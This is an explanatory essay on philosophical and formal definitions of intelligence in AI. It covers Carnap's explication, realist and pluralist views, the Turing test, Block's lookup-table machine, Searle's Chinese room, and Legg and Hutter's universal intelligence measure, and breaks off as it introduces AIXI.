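# Defining intelligence in AI: by what a system does, or as one underlying thing

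## What a definition of intelligence is asked to do

People use the word "intelligence" for the mental abilities someone shows when they learn quickly, reason well or solve a hard problem. Psychologists have tried to measure it in humans since the early twentieth century, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have tried to produce it in machines since the 1950s. Neither group has agreed on what it is. In *The Abilities of Man*, the English psychologist Charles Spearman (1927) described an American symposium at which fourteen leading authorities each explained the nature of intelligence. Almost all the explanations differed widely, and nobody tried to reconcile them. Some ninety years later, in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the AI researcher Pei Wang cited a survey that had found hundreds of definitions.

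Part of this disagreement is about minds and machines, but much of it arises because people want different things from a definition and treat two separate questions as one.

### Three jobs for a definition

Philosophers call a definition descriptive if it only reports how people already use a word, and they object to it if it doesn't fit that usage, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008). A statement that 52 experts signed in the 1990s comes close to a descriptive definition of intelligence. It describes intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that involves reasoning, planning, abstract thought and learning from experience. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) quotes it as a fairly mainstream view.

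However, ordinary usage doesn't settle new cases. People learned to apply the word "intelligence" to other people and a few animals, and those habits don't cover a program that answers almost any question but never starts anything on its own. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* includes an exchange about such a case. One side compares language models, which are programs that learn from text to produce text, with the Oracle of Delphi, arguing that an oracle could be intelligent even if it spoke only when asked. A critic replies that this doesn't address the real worry, which is that general intelligence may require agency.

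A writer can also fix a meaning for the work at hand, which philosophers call stipulation. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) takes general intelligence, "for the purposes of this paper", to be the capacity to acquire and use competencies in any domain, given enough time and information. Similarly, the *Intelligence* chapter of the textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, considers definitions based on imitation of humans, consciousness, likeness to the brain and speed of learning, then settles on capabilities, because a system that can plan and deceive well enough to do harm is dangerous however it acquired the skill. CeSIA also passes on safety researcher Victoria Krakovna's advice to talk about capabilities in discussions of AI risk and leave out the word "intelligence". A stipulated definition can't be refuted, but a writer can't fairly use one to draw conclusions about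 intelligence as everyone else means it.

What the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication falls between reporting and stipulating. It replaces a vague concept (the explicandum) with a sharper one (the explicatum) that can serve the same purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he judged a replacement by four criteria, each a matter of degree.

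- Similarity: people can use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one. Considerable differences are allowable. Zoologists took whales out of the class of fish, and biology was the better for it.
- Exactness: the rules for using the new concept are clear enough to connect it with other scientific concepts.
- Fruitfulness: the concept helps scientists to state laws and other general truths.
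- Simplicity: this matters least, and serves mainly to choose between candidates that do equally well otherwise.

Carnap developed these criteria for probability, but they also apply to intelligence. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, gives the deliberately silly example of defining intelligence as the time a person needs to run 100 metres. That definition would be exact and simple, but it would clearly fail on similarity. Wang sets tighter limits. A definition has to apply to an ordinary human being, but it can't rest on traits that only humans have, because that would make machine intelligence impossible by definition. It should also exclude a program that merely sorts a list. To be exact, it can't rely on "mind", "thinking" or "consciousness", which are no clearer than "intelligence" itself.

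These demands conflict, and Wang concedes that researchers weigh them subjectively. Carnap went further and held that no explicatum is the correct one, and that several can coexist for different purposes. Chen adopts Carnap's method but hopes to end the debate with one definition for both humans and machines, a result the method does not guarantee.

The British philosopher Peter Strawson complained that explication changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Carnap replied that many such problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language and go away once we use better terms. Strawson's complaint still partly applies to intelligence. Someone who wonders whether machines will become far more intelligent than people wants to know about the thing that worries them, and an elegant measure of a related property won't answer their question.

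Chen recounts another lesson from Carnap's work on probability. Scholars had been attacking one another's definitions of probability for years. Carnap looked at what each was trying to define and found two different concepts: how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis, and how often something happens in the long run. Much of the dispute was therefore between people who were defining different things. Something similar has happened with intelligence.

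### Two questions, four combinations

A functional account defines intelligence by what a system does or achieves, whatever goes on inside it, so two systems that behave identically in every situation are equally intelligent. Wang describes any agent, human or machine, by a triple ⟨P, S, A⟩ of the percepts it takes in, the internal states it passes through and the actions it performs. On a functional account, only P and A count. Legg and Hutter explicitly take this view. They treat intelligence as the "effect" of capacities such as reasoning and planning, and they leave open how an agent arrives at its actions.

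Other people think a system's internal procedures matter too. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) rejects purely behavioural criteria because they give no way to say that two systems with the same behaviour differ in intelligence, even when the systems use very different procedures. Defenders of the functional account won't be persuaded, since this objection only restates their view that systems with the same behaviour are equally intelligent. But there is good precedent for looking inside. John Locke distinguished the everyday idea of gold (yellow, heavy, malleable) from the hidden constitution on which those qualities depend, and chemists eventually found that constitution. Intelligence might also have a hidden constitution.

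Whether intelligence is one quantity or many is a separate question. If it is one, humans, animals and machines can all be ranked on a single scale. If it is many, one system can be ahead of another in some respects and behind in others, and there is no fact about which is more intelligent overall.

A definition can identify intelligence by what a system does or by what underlies its behavior, and either kind of definition can treat intelligence as one thing or several. Legg and Hutter define it by what an agent does and treat it as a single quantity, scoring the agent's success in many environments and adding up the results. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, also define general intelligence by success at many goals in many environments, but deny that it can be reduced to one number without arbitrary choices. Spearman proposed a single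 underlying "mental energy", which he believed came from an unknown physical source, according to Science News' *Essence of g*. The psychologist Howard Gardner proposed several underlying abilities, theorizing that human beings come prepared for a variety of specific intellectual operations.

| | One quantity | Many |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Legg and Hutter: success over all environments, added into one score | Chilson and Schwitzgebel: success over many goals and environments, with no privileged way to add it up |
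| What is inside the system | Spearman: a fund of "mental energy" | Gardner: several specific predispositions |

The unified-essence account, associated with Spearman, treats intelligence as one real property inside a system that causes its success at many different tasks. A single scale doesn't require such a property, though people often assume it does. Decathlon organisers, for example, need only a scoring rule to combine results from ten events into one ranking. They don't have to assume that a single property in the winner causes success in all ten.

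The result depends heavily on the rule, though. Suppose system A scores 0.9 at translation and 0.2 at chess, while system B scores 0.5 and 0.7. With equal weights, B scores higher overall, 0.60 to 0.55. If translation has three times the weight of chess, A scores higher, 0.725 to 0.55. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that for any formula that yields a precise level of general intelligence, there will be another, about as plausible, that yields a very different result. Someone who defends a single functional scale therefore has to justify the weights, but doesn't have to say anything about how the systems work internally.

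### Temperature and health

Reification is the mistake of treating a name or a statistical summary as if it were a thing with causal powers. For example, "She did well on the test because she is intelligent" explains nothing if "intelligent" means only that she does well on tests of this kind.

Sometimes, however, a word does refer to one underlying thing. People called objects warm, and then warmer than others, long before they could measure temperature in degrees. Carnap used this progression as a model of how scientific concepts develop. Early thermometer makers did not know what they were measuring. But different kinds of thermometer roughly agreed, their readings could be used in laws relating a gas's temperature to its pressure and volume, and physicists eventually traced temperature to the motion of molecules. In a simple gas, it is proportional to the molecules' average kinetic energy.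 So temperature turned out to be one quantity with a known physical basis, and it had been reasonable all along to say that heating a gas made it expand.

Health, by contrast, is a useful word even though no single property inside the body makes a person healthy. A doctor can say that a patient is healthier than last year, and an insurer can build a health index that predicts hospital bills. But being healthy requires the heart, the lungs, the immune system and much else to work well enough, and each can fail while the others keep working. A patient who gives up smoking may improve on many measures together, but that doesn't mean that an increase in a single quantity called health caused the improvements.

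Having a number does not show which case applies. Chen quotes Carnap on some psychological quantities that researchers had defined by describing tests exactly. The researchers expected to find laws connecting the test values with other things, found none, and eventually discarded the concepts as not fruitful.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, express the difference formally for AI systems. Let $f_M(t)$ be the score of model $M$ on task $t$, between 0 and 1. They define generality as the average of these scores over a stated range of tasks. To treat intelligence as the cause of the scores, one must also assume that each model has a hidden property $I(M)$, a list of $k$ numbers, and that each task has a function $g_t$ that turns this list into a score, so that $f_M(t) = g_t(I(M))$. They argue that evaluators don't need the hidden property because it adds nothing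 to the observed scores.

One of their illustrations is weaker than their conclusion. Three engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo, and the one who looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence" fails, supposedly because no finite $I(M)$ can accommodate the conflicting demands of the three sports. But the definition lets $I(M)$ be a list, so the engineer could write down three numbers, one for each sport, and recover every score perfectly.

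With enough numbers and a free choice of functions, the formula can fit any set of scores, so a good fit is not evidence of an underlying property. To show that intelligence is like temperature, someone would have to explain the scores with very few numbers (one, for a single scale) and identify those numbers independently of the scores. They could do this through a known mechanism, or through an intervention that altered the underlying property and changed performance across many tasks in the predicted way.

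### Realism and pluralism about intelligence

The same three Copenhagen researchers, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), have tried to show how much of the current argument about AI depends on views like these. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* places AI researchers on a spectrum between two positions. Most researchers never state their position, and it shows mainly in how they test systems and interpret results.

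Intelligence realists, in this scheme, make three claims: intelligence is the same single, universal computational process in every system that has it, scientists can discover that process, and different systems can be ranked by how well they approximate it. Pluralists reject all three. They think that intelligence consists of multiple processes with no common measure, that each can be understood only within its own ecological and evolutionary context, and that comparing the intelligence of different kinds of system is impossible or meaningless.

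Pluralists cite the desert ant, which crosses featureless ground and finds its way home by keeping track of the distances and directions it has travelled. In a forest that method would fail badly and landmarks would work better, so pluralists conclude that no way of navigating is best everywhere. Realists answer that ants and humans both approximate a solution to one abstract problem, planning a path under uncertainty. Pluralists think this "problem" exists only in the analyst's description. The example shows less than pluralists want, because the best method can vary with the terrain even if every method is fairly judged by how reliably it gets the animal home. It is much harder to say whether any common measure covers both navigation and, say, conversation, and the ant example doesn't help answer that.

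The main evidence from AI itself is that language models improve smoothly as developers add parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and training data. Realists interpret these scaling results as models converging on a general capacity. Oldenburg and colleagues cite the 2023 paper *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, in which Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues took the broad competence of OpenAI's GPT-4 as a sign of an early, incomplete general intelligence. Pluralists see statistical pattern matching that has become good enough for many kinds of text, and they suspect that some apparently sudden new abilities come from pass-or-fail scoring. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who represents the pluralist side here, warned against taking a narrow success for the first step towards general intelligence. She borrowed a comparison from the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who likened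 such claims to crediting the first monkey up a tree with progress towards the moon. Mitchell was writing in 2021, before GPT-4 existed, so her warning was not a reply to the *Sparks* paper.

The two camps seem to disagree partly about the data, although Oldenburg and colleagues conclude that they disagree only about what intelligence is. Realists expect more scale and better engineering to fix a model's failures, whereas pluralists expect systematic failures to persist in systems of this type, and researchers can check which happens. The failures listed in the paper come from models of 2024 and earlier, so they are weak evidence about the models of 2026. But even if every listed failure disappeared, realism would not follow, because more data and computing power could improve a hundred separate skills at once, much as giving up smoking improves several organs.

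The paper links realism to fear of superintelligence, a system that surpasses humans on the general scale and can pursue its goals in any domain. Realists therefore look for universal methods of alignment, meaning ways to make a system's aims fit human ones, and tend to favour rules that apply to any sufficiently capable system. The paper links pluralism to concern about harms in particular settings, such as bias in criminal justice, lost jobs and misinformation, and to rules for each application, as in the European Union's AI Act. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers worry about both kinds of danger. The connection between views of intelligence and views of risk is even looser than this suggests, since CeSIA's textbook takes very dangerous future systems seriously but discusses capabilities so that its warnings don't depend on what intelligence is.

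The paper also raises an objection to pluralism. If intelligence is whatever cognitive strategy lets a creature survive in its environment, then every surviving species is intelligent, and the word doesn't distinguish between them. Oldenburg and colleagues suggest that a pluralist might turn to other properties, such as how dangerous a system is to other agents or how efficiently it works in its environment.

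This counts against pluralists who forbid all comparison between systems, but not against everyone who thinks intelligence is many things. If one system does better than another at every task anyone cares about, it is more intelligent on any sensible weighting of those tasks, so the comparison doesn't require a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess machines are narrower than humans by almost any plausible metric, but they reject a ranking for all the mixed cases, where each system does better at something.

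Realism, as the paper defines it, holds both that intelligence is real and that it is one thing. Oldenburg and colleagues admit in a footnote that these claims are "technically separable", but defend joining them because they occur together in AI research. The claims don't occur together even in the paper's own examples. It uses Legg and Hutter's measure to illustrate realism because the measure adds all environments into one score, though Legg and Hutter make no claim about a universal process inside the agent. It also lists Gardner's theory among the traditions behind pluralism, though the several capacities Gardner describes are meant to be as real as Spearman's single one.

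## Intelligence as passing a test, and whether behaviour is enough

The most direct functional way to define intelligence is to pick a test and call whatever passes it intelligent. Psychologists have had such a definition since Boring (1923) wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* that "Intelligence is what the tests test."

The US Army tested its recruits during the First World War, and army psychologists reported that the average American had a "mental age" of about fourteen. Edwin Boring, an American psychologist, tried to calm people down by arguing that scores on these particular tests stop rising at about that age, while knowledge and skill presumably keep growing throughout adult life. Some competent army surgeons had scored low, but nobody questioned their value to the army.

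Testers had observed only that people differ greatly in their scores, that adults can't change their own scores much by trying, and that those who do well on one test tend to do well on the next. Boring thought that to discuss these facts rigorously, psychologists had to begin by defining measurable intelligence as the capacity to do well on an intelligence test. He wished they had chosen a more technical word than "intelligence".

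This is an early operational definition, which equates a concept with the result of a stated measuring procedure. Four years later the physicist Percy Bridgman generalised the idea into operationism, the doctrine that a concept such as length means nothing more than the operations people use to measure it.

Boring was less strict than the slogan suggests. He meant his definition to stand only "until further scientific observation allows us to extend" it, and he proposed to extend it through correlation. If people who score well on the tests also tend to do well at something else, he reasoned, that other capacity depends partly on intelligence. Within three pages he had moved from a measuring procedure to something close to a unified-essence account, calling intelligence a "common factor" in many abilities and comparing it to power in physics, which appears only through some machine.

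### What goes wrong when the test is the definition

If intelligence is just the score on one test, a second test measures something else by definition, however closely the two sets of scores agree. Bridgman accepted this for length, treating length measured with a rod and length measured with light rays as two concepts. Accepting it for intelligence is awkward, because nobody could then call one test a better measure of intelligence than another, or say that someone's score misrepresented their intelligence.

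A score also loses its meaning when the test moves to a new population. The journalist Walter Lippmann (1922), in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, warned against treating an intelligence test like a ruler. People have learned to isolate length and weight whether they are measuring soldiers, bricks or chlorine molecules, but they have not isolated intelligence in that way. For example, people who can hear a long list of digits and repeat it backwards tend to do well on other mental tests. Any phone can reverse a list of a million digits, but this doesn't show what else it can do. Chen complains that the media mislead the public in this way when they report an AI system's results on IQ tests and college entrance exams.

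Boring refused to count a rat's performance in a maze as a measure of intelligence until someone had shown that it correlated with what human tests measured. The same rule would work well for machines, although it is hard to see how anyone could follow it without some idea of intelligence that goes beyond the human test.

Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014) defend Boring's definition in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, though they remark that psychology students first learn about it as an example of silliness. Their defence assumes that abilities such as memory and language correlate because each helps the others to develop, and not because they share a single cause. An IQ score would then be an index like the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which summarises share prices but doesn't cause economic growth. Since there would be no hidden quantity behind the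 score, "intelligence" could only mean what the tests measure. Whether the assumption is true depends on the evidence about g, the general factor in human test scores.

They accept that choosing different subtests produces a conceptually different index, and they would choose between indexes on practical grounds, such as how well each predicts success at school or work. They would even consider counting the books a person owns. This makes the definition coherent, but anyone who selects a test because it predicts job success is relying on a standard outside the test, and an index that predicts careers in one society may not predict anything about a machine.

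### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) also proposed a test, but he was trying to avoid a definition. He began with the question "Can machines think?" He argued that if ordinary usage fixed the meaning of "think", an opinion poll could settle the answer, which he considered absurd. So he replaced the question with one about a game.

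In Turing's game, a man (A) and a woman (B) answer typed questions from an interrogator (C) of either sex, who sits in a separate room and knows them only as X and Y. C must say which is the man and which is the woman. A tries to make C decide wrongly, while B tries to help C. Turing then gives A's part to a machine and replaces the question "Can machines think?" with whether C will decide wrongly as often as when a man and a woman played. Later in the paper he has a man play B, which supports the usual reading of the test as a contest between a computer and a human being.

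The interrogator, C, therefore judges only which player is which, not whether either is intelligent, and the result is an error rate over many games. Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

Turing also conceded that a machine might do something that deserved to be called thinking, but so differently from a person that it lost the game. So passing could at most be enough for thinking, and failing would not show that a machine couldn't think. The philosopher Jack Copeland, who introduced Turing's paper in a 2004 collection, adds that Turing said in a 1952 discussion that he was not trying to define thinking. Many writers have nevertheless treated the game as a definition. The distinction matters because a definition has to hold in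 every conceivable case, whereas a practical test need only work on machines that someone could build.

The Turing test has also lost supporters as a practical test because many people believe ChatGPT passes it. Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023), in *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence*, note this belief and drop the test, because they think Turing wrongly assumed that sufficient skill at conversation implied intelligence. They deny that this moves the goalposts. It certainly looks as if it does, but an argument for the same conclusion existed long before any program could hold a conversation.

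### Block's machine

In 1956 Claude Shannon and John McCarthy pointed out that a machine could in principle satisfy Turing's test by looking up each reply in a sort of dictionary. The philosopher Ned Block developed this objection most fully in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), where he began by strengthening the view he meant to attack.

If intelligence simply is passing the Turing test, the test can never be wrong, so Block considered defining intelligence as a disposition to pass it. But human judges are unreliable. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist in some 200 lines of code, mostly by spotting keywords such as "father", and Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Judges might also reject an intelligent machine because its style seemed mechanical. Block therefore removed the judge from the definition and granted,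 for the sake of argument, that someone could say what makes a reply sensible. He also replaced the disposition with a capacity, because an intelligent person who is paralysed or pretending to be stupid may not be disposed to reply sensibly. His improved definition of conversational intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks.

He then described a machine with that capacity.

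1. Take every series of sentences that people could type, one after another, in an hour. English has a finite number of words, so the set is finite.
2. A huge team of programmers picks out the conversations in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent they might imitate a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.
3. The team stores all these conversations in the machine.
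4. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
5. The interrogator types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up.

Such a machine would reply sensibly to everything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster." It could even appear to learn. If someone taught it a card game, it might play better by the end of the hour, because the programmers had written out those conversations too.

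Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. He does not require the processing to be human. If Martians traded with us, wrote for our journals and made films that we enjoyed, he argues, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their minds worked on different principles. He claims only that some kinds of processing are too poor to count as intelligent. He also uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, and sets aside the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another. His argument therefore leaves open whether we could rank intelligent systems by their behaviour.

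Block first says the machine is stupid because any intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. If it makes a good pun, one of them thought of it. He compares it to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. In a note, however, he says the machine would be just as stupid if it had come together by cosmic accident, without programmers. The real fault is that its processing is so elementary. It lacks a "richness" that he admits he can't describe, beyond suggesting that it may involve abstract principles of learning and problem solving. His argument doesn't depend on describing it, since we can reject a definition of life that makes paper clips alive without having a better one.

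A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the fault in Block's machine lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its processing. Block had already considered one obvious gap in that behaviour, which is that conversations recorded last year contain no sensible remarks about this morning's news. He answered that the programmers could imitate a castaway who had heard nothing for twenty-five years, since a castaway can be perfectly intelligent. That seems right, so a critic would need to find some other difference in behaviour, even though the programmers have already catered for every possible remark.

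### Whether the size of the table matters

If a conversation is only 100 words long and draws on a vocabulary of 10,000, each position can hold any of $10^4$ words, so there are $(10^4)^{100} = 10^{400}$ possible strings. The observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms, so a table with one entry per atom would be too small by a factor of $10^{320}$.

The programmers could leave out most of those strings because they are gibberish. Block started from an estimate that there are $10^{30}$ grammatical English sentences of twenty words, and arbitrarily assumed that $10^{15}$ of them make sense. An hour's conversation of 100 sentences could then be any of $10^{1500}$ strings. He also described a smaller machine that stores only one reply to each remark, so the number of strings depends only on the interrogator's fifty sentences. On his figures, that is still $10^{750}$ strings.

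The obvious reply is that no such machine could exist, so anything that really passes must be working in some better way. Copeland defends Turing on these grounds, arguing that the table refutes a definition of thinking but that Turing claimed only that his test works in the actual world. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett went further in his 1978 response to an early version of Block's paper, and wanted to include feasibility in the definition itself. Intelligence would then be the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, in which every extra step multiplies the work.

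Block answered that a claim about what intelligence is must survive every logically possible case, including physically impossible ones. He also thought that Dennett's amendment conceded that behaviour is not enough, because a condition on how a system finds its replies is a condition on its internal processing. The amendment also leaves unclear whether a system must avoid the explosion altogether or only postpone it. The first reading may exclude people, since human thinking may only postpone the explosion, while the second might let in a smaller table. People get bored, ramble and misread questions, so a machine that only had to do as well as most of them might manage with fewer stored conversations and some of ELIZA's tricks.

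Block is right about the definition, but his opponents have the stronger case on evidence. Someone can weigh a machine and time its replies without opening it. A language model with $10^{12}$ parameters holds roughly $10^{13}$ bits, so it can't be conversing by looking up replies in a complete table. Good behaviour from a system of limited size is therefore strong evidence of richer processing. But the size limit matters only because it rules out a kind of processing, and Block's point is that the kind of processing matters.

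### A measure that penalises lookup tables

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, builds the objection to lookup tables into a formula. The intelligence density of a system $S$ is

$$I(S) = \frac{\log N(S)}{C(S)}$$

where $N(S)$ is the number of independent outputs the system can produce and $C(S)$ is the length of its full description, program and data together. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help anyone to describe the other more briefly.

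A table with $m$ entries of $b$ bits each has a density of $\log_2 m / (mb)$, which falls towards zero as the table grows. For the 100-word conversations, $\log_2 N$ is about 1,300 and $C$ is about $10^{403}$ bits, so the density is roughly $10^{-400}$. The multiplication method taught in schools takes about 800 bits to describe and works for numbers of any length. For two $n$-digit numbers, its density is about $6.6n/800$, which rises without limit as $n$ grows. Choi says that a system "knows" a domain when the number of its possible outputs grows without limit while its description stays fixed, and that it merely memorises when the description has to grow with the outputs.

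Choi reaches the same verdict as Block by examining a system's internals. Two systems with identical outputs can have very different densities, so the definition is not functional, although the paper calls it operational.

The density figure is a poor guide to intelligence. A single logic gate scores 0.25, and a brain of $10^{14}$ bits would need $\log_2 N$ to reach $2.5 \times 10^{13}$ to match it. Choi accepts this as a drawback of breadth and relies instead on whether density keeps growing. But the formula doesn't measure whether outputs are correct, and he concedes that a source of pure random noise technically meets the criterion, so he has to bring correctness back in to exclude it. An even simpler program, which repeats whatever the user types, is harder to exclude because its description is tiny and fixed, its outputs are as varied as its inputs, and it copies with perfect accuracy.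 The measure is good at separating rules from stored answers, but it can't separate intelligent rules from unintelligent ones that are also short and general.

Sritriratanarak and Garcia have the opposite problem. They promise a "purely functional, black-box definition", and they say a complete lookup table has skill but not intelligence. Yet the first term of their formula compares the system's internal model of the world with the real world, and an evaluator who sees only outputs can't tell whether such a model exists. They admit they don't know how to measure the formula's terms.

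### The Chinese room

The American philosopher John Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, brains, and programs* that running a program is never enough for understanding, whether the program is a lookup table or something far more sophisticated. He imagined a man who knows only English, alone in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People pass in questions in Chinese. By following the rules, the man passes out answers that seem to come from a native speaker, but he doesn't understand a word of them. Block disagreed with Searle and held that some symbol-manipulating systems are intelligent.

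Searle's Chinese room argument bears on intelligence only if intelligence requires understanding. According to the systems reply, the man in the room is just one component, and the question is what the whole system of man, rulebook and notes can do. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, so that the whole system was inside him, and still understand no Chinese. That may be true, but this man might solve a problem when asked in Chinese and fail at the same problem in English. The ability to solve it would exist, and it would belong to the procedure he had memorised.

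Another reply puts the program in a robot, with cameras and arms to connect its symbols to things. Searle answered that the man inside would only receive more symbols. But if the robot can find a fault in a pump, repair it and explain the repair, the man's ignorance is no reason to doubt the robot's competence. Someone who defines intelligence by success can therefore accept everything Searle says about understanding and still call the robot intelligent.

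Choi asks instead what the rulebook would have to contain. A Chinese speaker can ask for the product of any two numbers, and no finite book can list all the answers, so the book must contain a method. He locates the intelligence in that method. The proof works only if the test has no time limit, because there are only finitely many different questions an interrogator could ask in an hour, and a finite book could list the answers to all of them.

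### Ryle and Dennett in defence of behaviour

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle rejected the idea that an intelligent act is one with a special hidden cause. In a passage that Block quotes, he wrote that judging whether a performance is intelligent means inquiring into "capacities, skills, habits, liabilities and bents." On Ryle's view, the word "intelligent" works like "brittle". To call glass brittle is to say that it breaks easily, not to report some further event inside it.

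Trickery is less of a problem for this view than it seems, because a disposition covers what someone would do in many other circumstances. The man who copies the two grandmasters' moves could no longer play if one of them left, so Ryle can call him a fraud without looking inside his head. He can't dismiss Block's machine in the same way, because it has a sensible reply to every remark that anyone could make within the hour. A strict follower of Ryle has to call it intelligent for that hour, or else refuse to settle the question with imaginary machines.

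Dennett's defence relies on the intentional stance, which means treating a system as an agent with beliefs and goals and predicting that it will do whatever is rational given them. People predict chess programs this way, by asking which move would help the program to win. For Dennett, if the strategy works reliably across a wide range of cases, there is no further fact about whether the system really has beliefs. This directly answers Searle, because the strategy works as well on the room as on a Chinese speaker. However, it also works on Block's machine, which anyone could predict by asking what Aunt Bertha would say. Dennett excludes the machine by relying on the condition about exponential search, and he told Block that he accepted the definition in that amended form, so his defence depends on more than behaviour.

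Ryle's position also has a drawback. If "intelligent" only describes what a system would do, a system's intelligence can't cause its success, any more than brittleness is a further cause of breaking. An engineer who wanted the cause would have to study the mechanism. Block would also have the engineer study the mechanism, but he doesn't expect it to be the same in every intelligent system. His Martian example made him doubt that any single kind of processing lies behind all intelligent behaviour, so his case against behaviourism doesn't support the unified-essence account.

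## Intelligence as success across many goals and environments

Someone who defines intelligence by what a system does can accept Block's machine as intelligent. Legg and Hutter write that they "simply do not care" whether an agent gets its results from a clever algorithm or a gigantic lookup table, as long as it can solve a huge range of problems. They object to the Turing test on other grounds, because it covers only conversation and requires a machine to hide its speed at arithmetic and fake human typing errors. They wanted a measure that would also apply to dogs, flies and programs that don't use language.

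### Ten definitions and what they share

Legg and Hutter started from ten definitions by psychologists that they considered similar in perspective. Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test in 1905, emphasised judgement and the faculty of "adapting oneself to circumstances". W. F. Dearborn defined intelligence as the capacity to learn or profit from experience, and W. V. Bingham defined it as the ability to solve new problems. Robert Sternberg called it a person's skill in achieving whatever they want in life, such as good grades or a career in basketball.

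These definitions describe an individual that can succeed or fail in dealing with its environment, which implies some kind of goal. Most also stress learning, which implies that the individual can't know in advance everything it will face. Combining these features, Legg and Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

The ten definitions agree partly because of how Legg and Hutter chose them. They reasonably criticised Lewis Terman's "ability to carry on abstract thinking" for leaving abstract thinking undefined, and V. A. C. Henmon's "capacity for knowledge" because a library might qualify. But one of the ten they chose, by R. E. Snow, describes intelligence as "part of the internal environment" that shows itself when a person meets a demanding task. Their summary leaves out this reference to something inside the person.

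### The formula

The mathematical version uses the set-up of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. The environment gives the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head. If the coins are biased, a good player eventually notices and changes the guess.

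Rewards take the place of instructions, as they do for a dog that learns a trick for treats. A new goal is therefore just a new environment, with rewards for different things. An agent's universal intelligence is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V(\pi, \mu)$$

- $\pi$ is the agent: a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
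- $\mu$ is one environment: a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given what has happened so far.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V(\pi, \mu)$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.
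- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- $\Sigma$ is the instruction to add up the weighted rewards over every environment in $E$, and $\Upsilon$ (upsilon) is the total.

Some environments have to count for more than others, because there are infinitely many and equal weights would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter choose the weights using Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. People asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 next. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so they reward using Occam's razor. A measure that gives simple environments more weight also rewards using it, on average.

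Success has to be averaged over many environments, because good reasoning sometimes fails and a single environment can reward stupidity. Suppose a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each one, giving you the note whenever you say yes. By the thirteenth note any sensible person would say yes, but this time the stranger shoots anyone who does. Someone not intelligent enough to have spotted the pattern might say no and survive.

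Under these weights, if the rules of chess took 1,000 bits to describe, perfect play would add at most $2^{-1000}$ to an agent's score. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, therefore scores lower than a trivial program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards and usually repeats the best one. Legg and Hutter are happy with this result because Deep Blue could only play chess. They are less sure how people would score. Much of the human brain specialises in handling information from human senses, and they wonder whether some learning algorithms might score about as well as we do. A measure that left this question open would differ greatly from the ordinary concept of intelligence.

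*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The appeal does seem incomplete, because the razor is a rule about which explanation to try first, and someone can follow it while still thinking that success in complicated environments matters more.

### AIXI

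The agent with the highest possible $\Upsilon$ is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. At every turn, AIXI weights each computable environment by how simple it is and how well it fits the agent's history so far. It then uses these weights to calculate the expected future reward of every possible course of action, and takes the first step of the best one.

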